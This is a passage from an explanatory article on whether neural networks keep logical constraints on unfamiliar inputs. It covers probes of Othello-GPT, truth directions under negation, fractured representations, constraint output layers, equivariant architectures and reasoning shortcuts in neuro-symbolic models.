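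| Decoder | Transfer from digits to blocks | Loss, links between relations | Loss, transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic comparator | Excellent | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Plain network | Some decline | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| TransR | About as accurate as on digits, where it was clearly the worst | 1.02 | 0.71 |
| NTN | Some decline | 1.92 | 1.50 |
| HolE | Some decline | 6.61 | 4.30 |

The column on transfer follows the paper's main text. The caption of the paper's accuracy chart is more favorable to the plain network, grouping it with the dynamic comparator as retaining good performance, and less favorable to TransR, listing it among the decoders that declined.

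For comparison, a decoder that always answered 0.5 would have a loss of 1.86 on the links between relations, because only five of the 32 combinations of answers are possible for a pair of numbers. Its loss on transitivity would be 0.13. NTN and HolE did worse than this decoder on both. Only the dynamic comparator did better on transitivity, so the other models must have been confidently wrong about some of the triples.

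For a tester, the most useful result is that consistency at points no digit occupied predicted transfer to the blocks much better than consistency on the digits' own vectors did. A lower loss for links between relations should go with higher accuracy on the blocks, so their correlation should be negative. On the digits' vectors, the rank correlation was 0.25, which has the wrong sign. It was −0.77 on random vectors drawn from a bell curve fitted to the digits' vectors, and −0.60 on vectors outside the smallest box that contains all the digits' vectors. However, these correlations pool five very different designs at four training settings, and may largely reflect the gap between the dynamic comparator and the rest.

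The comparator's success is not very surprising, because the form of its decoder largely ensures that the constraint holds, as the softmax over three states did for the cat and the grin. Suppose the comparator answers "greater" when a − b, measured along one direction, exceeds a threshold t that is zero or more. If a − b and b − c both exceed t, then a − c exceeds 2t and therefore t, so transitivity holds for any three vectors, however far they are from the digits. This success doesn't show that an ordinary network would learn order as a single concept.

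### Editing the board inside Othello-GPT

Random vectors can reveal whether probes contradict each other, but not whether the network uses the information the probes read. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested this by changing the representation of the board inside Othello-GPT, a small Transformer. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must enclose at least one line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the enclosed discs change colour.

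Othello-GPT learned from 20 million random legal games, each given only as a list of squares. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. A second version, whose training games excluded one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%, which memorised sequences can't explain.

A probe with one hidden layer classified each tile as black, white or empty. At the seventh of the network's eight layers, it misclassified about 1.7% of the tiles, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights.

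Li and colleagues stopped the network partway through its calculation, picked one tile, and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe reported a different state for that tile, such as a black disc instead of a white one. In one of their examples, the next layer restored the tile's original state, so they repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last. They then compared the legal moves on the edited board with the same number of the model's most probable moves. Each illegal move on the model's list counted as one error, as did each legal move missing from it.

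| Edited position | Cases | Average errors if the predictions had not changed | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable in a legal game | 1,000 | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Not reachable in any legal game | 1,000 | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Since the two lists have the same length, every wrong move on the model's list takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at most 6% of the reachable positions had any error, and the same reasoning gives at most 3% for the unreachable positions.

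The change in predicted moves is strong evidence because no legal game reaches these boards, so they are outside the training distribution, yet the rules of Othello still determine which moves are legal on them. It also answers the objection that gradient descent might have found edits that merely fool the probe, as an adversarial image fools a classifier. Such edits would have left the predicted moves unchanged, but the moves changed to fit the new board.

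The test has limits. Each edit changed only one tile, the starting layer was the one that worked best, and the scoring used the known number of legal moves. A model could pass the test and still assign a sizeable probability to an illegal move.

A linear probe can fail because of the labels it is trained on, even when the model represents the information linearly. This happened with Othello-GPT. Linear probes misread at least 20% of the tiles, so Li and colleagues concluded that the board had no simple linear form. A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that it does, if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". "Mine" refers to the player about to move, so whether such a disc is black depends on whose turn it is. "Black" is therefore an exclusive-or of "mine" and "white to move",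 which no linear probe can compute from those two features. With the new labels, simple vector arithmetic was enough to control the model's moves.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labels, and found that the models had learned very similar board features. They called this considerably stronger evidence than before. The results make it unlikely that only one network represents the board this way. But high accuracy on ordinary games doesn't show how a model works out the board, or whether it would still get the board right after a strange game.

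### A board assembled from local rules

The main challenge to the Othello result came from jylin04 and colleagues, who argued on the AI Alignment Forum in 2024 that Othello-GPT has no general rule for flipping discs and relies on a large collection of local heuristics. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) quote one of these heuristics in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*: if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

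The heuristic is often right, but not always. Suppose the move at A4 captures discs along a diagonal, while B4, C4 and D4 all hold the current player's discs and E4 is empty. Nothing flips in that line because there is no opposing disc at the far end, yet the heuristic marks all three discs as the opponent's. Other heuristics may cancel the mistake, and something evidently does on random games, because otherwise the model would make more illegal moves.

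The two findings are compatible because they concern different steps. The network first has to work out the board from the moves, then the legal moves from the board. The heuristic about A4 belongs to the first step. The edits bypass that step by putting a board straight into the network, and the results suggest that the second step is fairly general, at least for boards that differ from a real one by one tile. A network like this could apply the rules correctly to the wrong board. To find out how often that happens, a tester would need legal games chosen to make the heuristics fail, perhaps by an adversary like the illegal move oracle for chess.

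### Do truth directions obey logic?

Language models allow a more ambitious test, because logic supplies constraints that hold for every statement. Several research groups have reported that true and false statements lie on opposite sides of a plane in a model's internal representation. The direction perpendicular to this plane is called the "truth direction". If it does track truth, a statement and its negation should fall on opposite sides of the plane. "A and B" should fall on the true side only when both parts do, and "A or B" when at least one does.

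In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four types of probe on plain affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negated statements. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC, the probability that a true statement scores higher than a false one, was above 0.5. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the version of that model trained to follow instructions.

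The probes found a direction that the model had learned. When the team gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained probes on one topic, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 with the real weights. Probes trained on single statements also did better than chance on conjunctions ("and") and disjunctions ("or"), which the team tested only in Llama-3.1-8B. On three of the topics, they did notably better on conjunctions than on disjunctions.

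An AUROC above 0.5 shows only that a probe ranks true statements above false ones more often than chance, and even an AUROC of 1 would not show that the constraints hold. For example, a probe could give 0.9 to "Paris is in France", 0.6 to "Paris is not in France", 0.2 to "Paris is in Spain" and 0.95 to "Paris is not in Spain". The true statement scores higher in both the affirmative pair and the negated pair, so the AUROC is 1 for each. But with a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true.

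The results for "and" and "or" have a similar gap. A probe that ignores the connecting word and averages the truth of the two parts would give 1 when both are true, 0.5 when one is, and 0 when neither is. This ranks all true conjunctions above all false ones, and does the same for disjunctions, so the probe would get a perfect AUROC on each. But when only one part is true, it would give "A and B" the same score as "A or B", even though only the second is true. A real test of the constraint would use the same A and B throughout, and count how often "A and B" scores higher than A or "A or B" scores lower than A.

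Researchers also disagree about why probes fail on negation. Levinstein and Herrmann attributed such failures to the probes in 2024. Bao and colleagues attribute them to the models, because simple probes work in stronger models and different types of probe give almost the same results there. They also found that in Llama-2-7B, true and false statements were clearly separated for only one topic.

But a probe can fail on negation even when the model represents truth correctly, for the same reason the cat detector failed at (1,0). Suppose the model has one feature, t, that is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and another, q, that is +1 when the things mentioned belong together, as Paris and France do, and −1 when they don't. On affirmative statements t and q are always equal, so a maximum-margin probe gives them equal weight and computes t + q. On negated statements q is the opposite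 of t, so the sum is zero and the probe does no better than chance. Training the probe on both affirmative and negated statements would separate the two features. So the experiment shows that truth is easier to find in the stronger models, but it doesn't show that the weaker ones lack it.

The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, and nothing in it shows whether the trend with capability continues in current systems.

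### Fractured and entangled representations

In the truth experiments, the same fact might have one representation in affirmative sentences and another in negated ones. Kumar and colleagues' fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that networks trained towards a fixed objective tend to split a single concept in this way, into disconnected pieces that each work only in some contexts, and to mix together things that should be independent. They contrast this with a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism per concept and keeps different concepts separate.

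Their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. The network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole image. Any neuron's activations across the pixels also form an image, which makes the internal representation visible. Some of these networks come from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew them.

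One Picbreeder network draws a roughly symmetric skull. Kumar and colleagues took the same architecture, gave it new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only at the output. When they varied one weight at a time, the Picbreeder skull opened its mouth or winked, while the trained skull became distorted and lost its symmetry.

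Training in this experiment covered every pixel, so there are no off-distribution inputs to test. Both networks keep the symmetry on every pixel, and the violation appears only when someone changes the weights. It therefore matters for what the network does after further training, but not for what it does now.

*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) uses the function y = |x| to show how fine-tuning can preserve or break a learned symmetry. A network can compute the function as w·(r(x) + r(−x)), where r keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and w = 1 is a shared weight. Another network could use separate weights, u·r(x) + v·r(−x), with u and v both equal to 1. Both outputs are symmetric. Suppose both networks are then fine-tuned towards a slope of 1.2, using only positive x. If fine-tuning changes w, the slope changes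 on both sides and the output stays symmetric. With separate weights, only u changes, so the output becomes 1.2 at x = 1 but remains 1 at x = −1.

Lehman and Stanley repeatedly fine-tuned networks on part of the input range, first towards a variation and then back to the original, and measured the damage on the rest of the range. Networks with unified representations, which they built by hand or took from Picbreeder, forgot substantially less than networks trained from scratch. This advantage depended on whether the new data suited the representation, and even a compatible change could break the symmetry if it was too large.

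They also point out that data can fit more than one unified representation. Between −1 and 1, |x| is identical to a triangle wave that rises and falls forever. A network that learned the wave would have an equally unified representation, but its output would differ from |x| everywhere outside that range. A unified representation therefore extends some regularity beyond the data, but not necessarily the one the tester has in mind.

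### Doubts about extending the hypothesis to large models

Fitting one picture does little to make a network learn that skulls in general are symmetric, whereas a large model is trained on many faces, sums and sentences. Kumar and colleagues concede that more examples might cause a network to unify a concept, and that Transformers, which share weights across positions, might behave differently. They don't claim that gradient descent must produce fractured representations. They also checked whether a different choice of axes would reveal hidden order in the network trained on the skull, and report that it didn't.

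The paper's evidence from large models is thin. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but failed each time with an ape's. Separate mechanisms for the same task could explain these failures, but so could a single mechanism that handles unfamiliar material poorly. GPT-4o may simply be worse at drawing an ape's hand.

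GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with the animals. Kumar and colleagues reply that better coverage may hide fractured representations without repairing them, as in the skull example. That is possible, but it makes their hypothesis hard to refute by testing behaviour, so studies of the mechanism are stronger evidence. Besides the Othello heuristics, Kumar and colleagues cite work in which Claude added 36 and 59 partly by using a rough rule for numbers near 40 and 50.

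Newer experiments suggest fracture is not inevitable, at least in small networks. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports partly factored picture networks obtained by gradient descent, but only at certain depths and with certain wiring. The method removes neurons that duplicate others and retrains the rest, which in one case cut the number of weights from 5,477 to 343. The researchers scored each network by the share of its weights they could disturb while a vision-language model still recognised the object. Networks pruned to the same size by three standard methods scored zero. A weight that does almost nothing would also pass this test, so the score partly measures robustness. The researchers did not test Transformers.

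Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a small Transformer. A second network learns to compress the first network's activations, and the first network is rewarded for being easy to compress, which favours regular patterns. The task was division modulo 97, where networks often fit the training examples quickly and master the remaining ones only much later. In one run without the extra reward, the network fitted the training examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to master the rest. The reward cut the median number of steps needed to master them roughly twelvefold. The network eventually masters them without the reward too, so the result is about speed, and the step count excludes training the second network. Sheppard and colleagues leave open how the reward would affect large language models.

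Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who helped propose the original hypothesis, also co-wrote the forgetting study and the compression study. Findings from a separate group, Do and colleagues, support the claim that ordinary training usually produces fractured picture networks. Nobody in this line of work has yet measured how fractured a frontier model is.

### Three explanations for a violation

Suppose a network's outputs, or the probes attached to it, give "grin" and "no cat" for a drawing in which a grin requires a cat. The probe may be faulty, the network may be using its representation incorrectly, or the two concepts may not share a representation at all. Each problem has a different remedy, so it helps to know which one applies.

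| Explanation | What the tester would expect to find | Likely example |
|---|---|---|
| The probe is faulty | The violation disappears with better labels, other training examples or another type of probe | "Black" and "white" tiles in Othello-GPT |
| The representation is sound, but the output ignores it | Probes give correct answers where the output is wrong | Leg counts in vision-language models |
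| There is no shared representation | A probe or an edit that works in one context fails in another | The two halves of the trained skull |

A faulty probe is the easiest of these to rule out. The tester can train several types of probe, include examples where one concept applies and the other doesn't, and try other ways of labelling the same facts. Running the probes on a copy of the network with random weights shows how well they can do without anything the network has learned. If every probe fails, the tester can conclude only that a reasonable range of probes didn't find the concept, not that it is absent. In Othello-GPT, trying one more set of labels changed the conclusion.

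If the probes are right and the output is wrong, the information is present but has too little influence on the output, as seems to have happened with the leg counts in Vo and colleagues' test. The tester can check this by changing the concept in the representation. If the output changes to match, as it did in Othello-GPT, the network uses the concept. If it doesn't, the network may be ignoring the concept, but the tester may also have edited the wrong direction, or a later layer may have restored the old value from another copy.

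Checking whether a network lacks a shared representation requires at least two contexts. In the cat and grin example, a tester could find the "cat" direction in photographs and use it to remove the cat from the network's representation of both photographs and drawings. If the "grin" output drops in photographs but stays high in drawings, the network has linked the two concepts only in the context where the data showed them together. Training on more photographs would not fix this. Training on drawings might, though possibly by adding a second, separate link.

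## Building constraints into a model

Adding drawings to a training set of photographs may add a missing link between "grin" and "cat", but only for inputs similar to the new data. Engineers can instead build the link into the model as a constraint. The main methods guarantee different things on inputs unlike the training data.

| Method | Where the constraint acts | Guarantee on an off-distribution input |
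|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the training loss | On training inputs | None |
| Data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training examples) | On training inputs and their copies | None |
| Output layer that allows only consistent answers | On every input | The answers satisfy the constraint |
| Architecture with a built-in symmetry | On every input | The prediction changes with the input as the symmetry requires |

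### Penalties during training

The semantic loss is a penalty that grows as a model gives more probability to forbidden combinations of outputs. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the constraint holds, usually with the outputs treated as independent. "A grin implies a cat" fails only for "grin, no cat", so if the model gives probability g to "grin" and c to "cat", the semantic loss is

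L = −ln(1 − g(1 − c)).

Strömfelt and colleagues measured consistency with the same quantity. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus L times a chosen weight.

In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) review methods that combine neural networks with logic. They point out that the semantic loss is used only during training, and that even if it is zero on the training data, it may not be zero on off-distribution inputs.

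This can happen with the maximum-margin cat and grin detectors. When their nearest training points score exactly ±1, L is at most 0.22 on the three training points and 0.76 at the missing corner, (1,0). Tripling all the weights lowers L to at most 0.05 on the training points but raises it to 2.38 at the corner. The increase doesn't affect training, because training never evaluates L at the corner.

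Adding the penalty probably wouldn't change which detectors gradient descent finds here. Late in training, g is close to 1 on the grinning cat, so L is roughly 1 − c, which is roughly the cat detector's ordinary loss on that example. With a weight of 1, the penalty therefore acts like a second copy of the grinning cat in the cat detector's data and a second copy of the empty scene in the grin detector's. Duplicates don't move a maximum-margin boundary, so training should still end at the pair of detectors that breaks the constraint.

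The formula for L contains no labels, so engineers can also apply the penalty to unlabelled or artificial inputs, including (1,0) itself. However, it still applies only to inputs used in training. The LCP loss and LogicNet have the same limitation because they also act only during training.

### Layers that allow only consistent outputs

In 2020, Eleonora Giunchiglia and Thomas Lukasiewicz proposed a simple output layer for hierarchies of classes. The network computes a raw score for every class. The layer then sets each class's output to the highest raw score among that class and its descendants. The table shows an example with three nested classes.

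| Class | Raw score | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal | 0.90 | max(0.90, 0.35, 0.60) = 0.90 |
| Dog | 0.35 | max(0.35, 0.60) = 0.60 |
| Beagle | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the raw scores give "beagle, not a dog", while the outputs give "beagle, dog, mammal". A parent's maximum includes every score in its child's maximum, so the parent's output can never be lower than the child's. The labels therefore respect the hierarchy for any input and any weights, as long as all the classes share one threshold.

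If the picture shows a fox, however, the raw scores contain one error, "beagle", and the layer removes the contradiction by adding a second error, "dog".

The maximum rule works when each constraint is that one label requires another. A more general layer calculates a probability for every combination of labels, sets the forbidden ones to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to 1. For the maximum-margin detectors at (1,0), this gives 0.42 to "grinning cat", 0.42 to "no cat" and 0.16 to "plain cat". The maximum rule gives 0.73 to both "grin" and "cat". Both results are consistent, but the difference between them comes from the choice of layer rather than from evidence about what is at (1,0).

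The more general layer has to output the most probable allowed combination, because applying a threshold to each label separately could still break a rule. For example, if exactly one of three labels must be true and each has a probability of one third, a threshold of 0.5 would mark all three false.

Another difficulty is that the rules of *ROAD-R* still allow millions of combinations. Systems such as DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, compile the rules into a compact circuit that avoids repeating shared parts of the calculation. Marconato and colleagues note that the problem is still intractable in the worst case.

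A model can use the rules at test time and still produce inconsistent outputs. For example, logic tensor networks, which express rules in fuzzy logic, first choose the most probable concepts and then the label that fits them best. If those concepts already break a rule, the output can be inconsistent.

### Symmetry in the architecture

Some constraints link a model's outputs on different inputs. For example, if someone rotates a whole scene, the predicted motion of its objects should rotate by the same angle. A network with this property is equivariant, meaning that f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every rotation g. Engineers can choose layers that satisfy this equation whatever their weights.

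Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, studied networks that encode a scene as a vector and predict the vector for the next moment. If the world behaves the same way when rotated, rotating the scene rotates both the predicted vector and the correct one. Rotating both vectors together doesn't change the distance between them, so the prediction error must be the same at every orientation.

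Wang trained models on a limited range of orientations and tested them on others. For each model, he divided the error at the worst unseen orientation by the error at the familiar ones. The ratio was 1.00 for the equivariant models. For ordinary networks with several times as many parameters, the median ratio was 12.7 in a two-dimensional block-pushing task and 17.2 for three-dimensional point clouds. On recorded movements of a real robot arm, the ordinary network's error averaged over all rotations was 11.4 times its error at familiar orientations, compared with 1.000 times for the equivariant network.

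The theorem guarantees a ratio of 1.00, so measuring it only checks that the code is correct. The real finding is that the ordinary networks failed, but they had no rotated examples to learn from. When Wang gave them copies of the training data rotated to cover all orientations, the ratio fell to between 1.06 and 1.46, which closed most of the gap but never made the errors exactly equal.

An equivariant model's errors can be equal across orientations and still be large. In one three-dimensional test, the equivariant model's error was about 0.43, on a scale where always predicting "no change" gives an error of 1, and the model had no advantage on familiar orientations. Wang, the only author, ran the experiments at laptop scale, so they don't show whether the comparison would hold for large models.

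### Consistent answers with the wrong meaning

Constraint layers guarantee that a model's answers agree with each other, but not that they are correct. In many systems, a network detects concepts in an image and a fixed rule computes the final answer from them. A driving system might detect "pedestrian" and "red light" and stop if it finds either. Because labelling concepts is expensive, training often checks only the final answer. The network may then output "red light" whenever it detects a pedestrian. The car still stops at the right times and the rule is always satisfied, but the "red light" concept has the wrong meaning.

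Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. It causes harm when someone reuses the concept. If engineers put the same detectors in an ambulance that is allowed to run red lights in an emergency, it could fail to stop for a pedestrian in the road.

Suppose a network reads handwritten digits one at a time but is trained only on the sums of pairs. The training data contain a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. The network can fit both sums while misreading every digit, for example by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding two more pairs rules out every wrong reading. To fit a pair of 5s with the sum 10, the network must read 5 correctly, and it must then read 4 correctly to fit the sum 9. To fit a 3 and a 5 with the sum 8, it must also read 3 correctly, and it must then read 2 correctly to fit the sum 5.

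If the network is trained only on whether the sum is odd or even, no amount of data is enough. It can read each even digit as any of the five even digits and each odd digit as any of the five odd ones, which allows 5^10 readings. Another 5^10 readings swap odd and even throughout, which leaves the parity of every sum unchanged. Only one of these 19,531,250 readings is correct, but all of them satisfy the rule on every possible pair.

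In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025), Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues measured the effect with DeepProbLog, giving it the correct rules. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed and false detections.

| Task | F1, final answers | F1, concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Parity of the sum | 0.99 | 0.43 |
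| Scenes of simple objects, classified by a logical formula | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Dashcam images, choice of driving action | 0.69 | 0.44 |

The scoring matches learned concepts to the true ones they fit best, so the low scores can't be explained by concepts simply having different names. In the driving task the final answers were also fairly poor, so ordinary recognition errors probably account for part of the low concept score. These figures show that shortcuts are common on benchmarks that allow them, but Marconato and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how often they occur in real applications.

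### Shortcuts in the rule itself

A concept bottleneck model also predicts concepts first and then computes the answer from them, but it usually learns the second step from data, so the rule can be wrong as well as the concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues trained such a model on the parity task without any pairs of an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can fit the remaining pairs by reading every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, then subtracting the second value from the first. On the missing pairs this gives −1, which is neither of the two possible answers.

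The team then tested whether extra supervision helped. They gave some models labels for the digits, some models examples of the correct answer for given digits, and some models both.

| Digit labels | Examples of the rule | F1, familiar pairs | F1, missing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| No | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes | No | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The missing pairs play the same role as the corner (1,0). Even the model with both kinds of supervision hadn't fully learned the rule. When the team fed the true digits into the model's second step, it scored only 0.69 on the missing pairs.

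### What reduces shortcuts

The most direct way to prevent shortcuts is to label the concepts. In Marconato and colleagues' comparison, labels prevented all shortcuts on the arithmetic and logic benchmarks but not on the dashcam images. Labelling only a few examples per concept succeeded and failed on the same benchmarks and needs much less annotation, but the method assumes that images of different concepts form separate clusters inside the network.

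Extra tasks can also help if they distinguish readings that fit the first task equally well. Marconato and colleagues suggest training on both the sum and the product of two digits. For the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2), this still allows a reading that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3, because the sums and products stay the same. The paper claims that only the correct reading remains, but that would require a third task, such as whether the first digit is larger than the second.

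Having the network process each object separately removes many shortcuts with few drawbacks. For the parity of two binary digits, a network that processes both images together has 15 shortcuts, while one that processes each image separately has only one, which swaps 0 and 1. Methods without labels are less reliable. In Bortolotti and colleagues' parity tests with a learned rule, it often didn't help to train the model to reconstruct its input or to use all its concepts equally. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to give altered copies of an image the same concepts, stopped the model from merging different digits but didn't improve the concept scores.

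When no remedy is available, a method called bears can at least show which concepts to distrust. It trains several concept detectors to find different shortcuts, then averages their predictions. If one detects a pedestrian where another detects a red light, the average is uncertain about both concepts but stays confident about green lights, on which they agree. Like Armstrong's concept extrapolation, bears uses disagreement between models that all fit the data.

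### Incomplete rules and hidden warnings

A constraint layer that enforced a regularity such as "a dog has four legs" would wrongly rule out every exception. But building in a symmetry that is only approximately true may still help. When Wang made his simulated world less symmetric, the equivariant model's error at unseen orientations rose, but it stayed below the ordinary network's even when he broke more than half of the symmetry.

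Complete rules are hard to write. Bocklandt, Derkinderen and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Theory Revision through Predicate Invention*, give the example of an expert who identifies birds by their hollow bones and so excludes penguins. Their method starts from an expert's rules and revises them by adding conditions or new learned concepts. It was the only method they tested that significantly improved on the initial rules in every setting. But revisions learned from data can still be wrong on kinds of input that the data lack.

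Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2025), in *LogicCBMs*, let a concept bottleneck model find all the rules itself by adding logic gates. Each gate takes two concepts and learns which of 16 logical operations to apply, producing rules such as "white fur or brown fur, but not both" for an arctic fox. Accuracy rose from 75.20% to 81.13% on a set of bird photographs and from 55.39% to 68.46% on CIFAR-100.

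The gates in LogicCBMs produce extra features for the classifier but don't constrain the concepts feeding them, which can still contradict each other. Random pairs of concepts worked as well as learned pairs, which suggests much of the gain came from having more flexible features. On artificial data with a known rule, the model did recover the rule.

Srinivas, Niemeijer and Köster (2026) argue in *Learning to Reason* that useful rules are often unavailable for real images, so they generate random rules about unnamed concepts. Training then gives the concepts whatever meaning makes the rules useful. They report better recognition on everyday photographs and medical images, but because the rules don't describe the world, satisfying them doesn't show whether "grin, no cat" can occur.

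A layer that prevents contradictions also hides evidence that an input is unusual. At (1,0), the maximum-margin detectors disagree, giving 0.73 to "grin" and 0.27 to "cat". After the maximum rule, both outputs are 0.73, exactly the same as for a real grinning cat. With this layer in place, a system that rejects contradictory inputs as possible attacks would not detect any.

Engineers can keep the warning by recording the raw scores before the layer changes them. With the more general layer, they can record how much probability the allowed combinations had before rescaling, which is 0.80 for the grinning cat and 0.47 at (1,0). But if the layer is present during training, the raw scores may become less informative. Under the maximum rule, a high "grin" score is enough to produce the answer "cat", so pictures of grinning cats do little to train the cat detector. The two raw scores could then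 disagree even on ordinary pictures.

### Built-in structure or more data

Many researchers think writing constraints by hand isn't worth the effort. They often cite a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who argued that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. On this view, a large enough model trained on broad enough data will learn the constraints that matter, including those that nobody could write down.

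Some evidence supports their view. Kang and colleagues' models handled new combinations of objects much better after training on more varied videos. In *Seeking in Space*, three leading models rarely gave contradictory answers when the benchmark supplied the route. Marconato and colleagues expect broad training to prevent some reasoning shortcuts, because a model that matches huge numbers of images to captions probably has to separate basic concepts such as colour and shape.

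But more data helped much less where it didn't cover the test conditions. The same video models barely improved outside their training range, and Balogh and Jelasity's strongest adversary still almost always beat the chess models trained on the most random games. Those models were small, so the results don't rule out improvement at a much larger scale. The evidence on current large models is less direct. Several still miscount legs and wheels in edited pictures, and Marconato and colleagues cite findings that such models can misidentify basic visual concepts and have limited logical consistency.

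Wang's augmentation result is perhaps the best direct comparison, and it partly supports both sides. The ordinary network came close to the equivariant one without any change to its architecture. But Wang had to know that rotation was the relevant symmetry to generate the rotated copies, so human knowledge entered through the data rather than the architecture. A program can also rotate any example automatically, whereas augmentation is harder for "a grin implies a cat" because someone has to make pictures of grin-shaped curves without fur and decide what they show.

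None of these studies ran a decisive test, which would be to train two large models on the same broad data, one with built-in constraints and one without, and compare them on inputs outside that data.

In many applications, engineers can combine a large model with built-in constraints. For example, a program can remove every illegal move from a chess model's options before the model picks one. This works because the rules of chess are complete and the program has access to the exact position. A program can also make a network's answers about photographs follow the rule "a grin implies a cat", but it still depends on the network to detect the grin.
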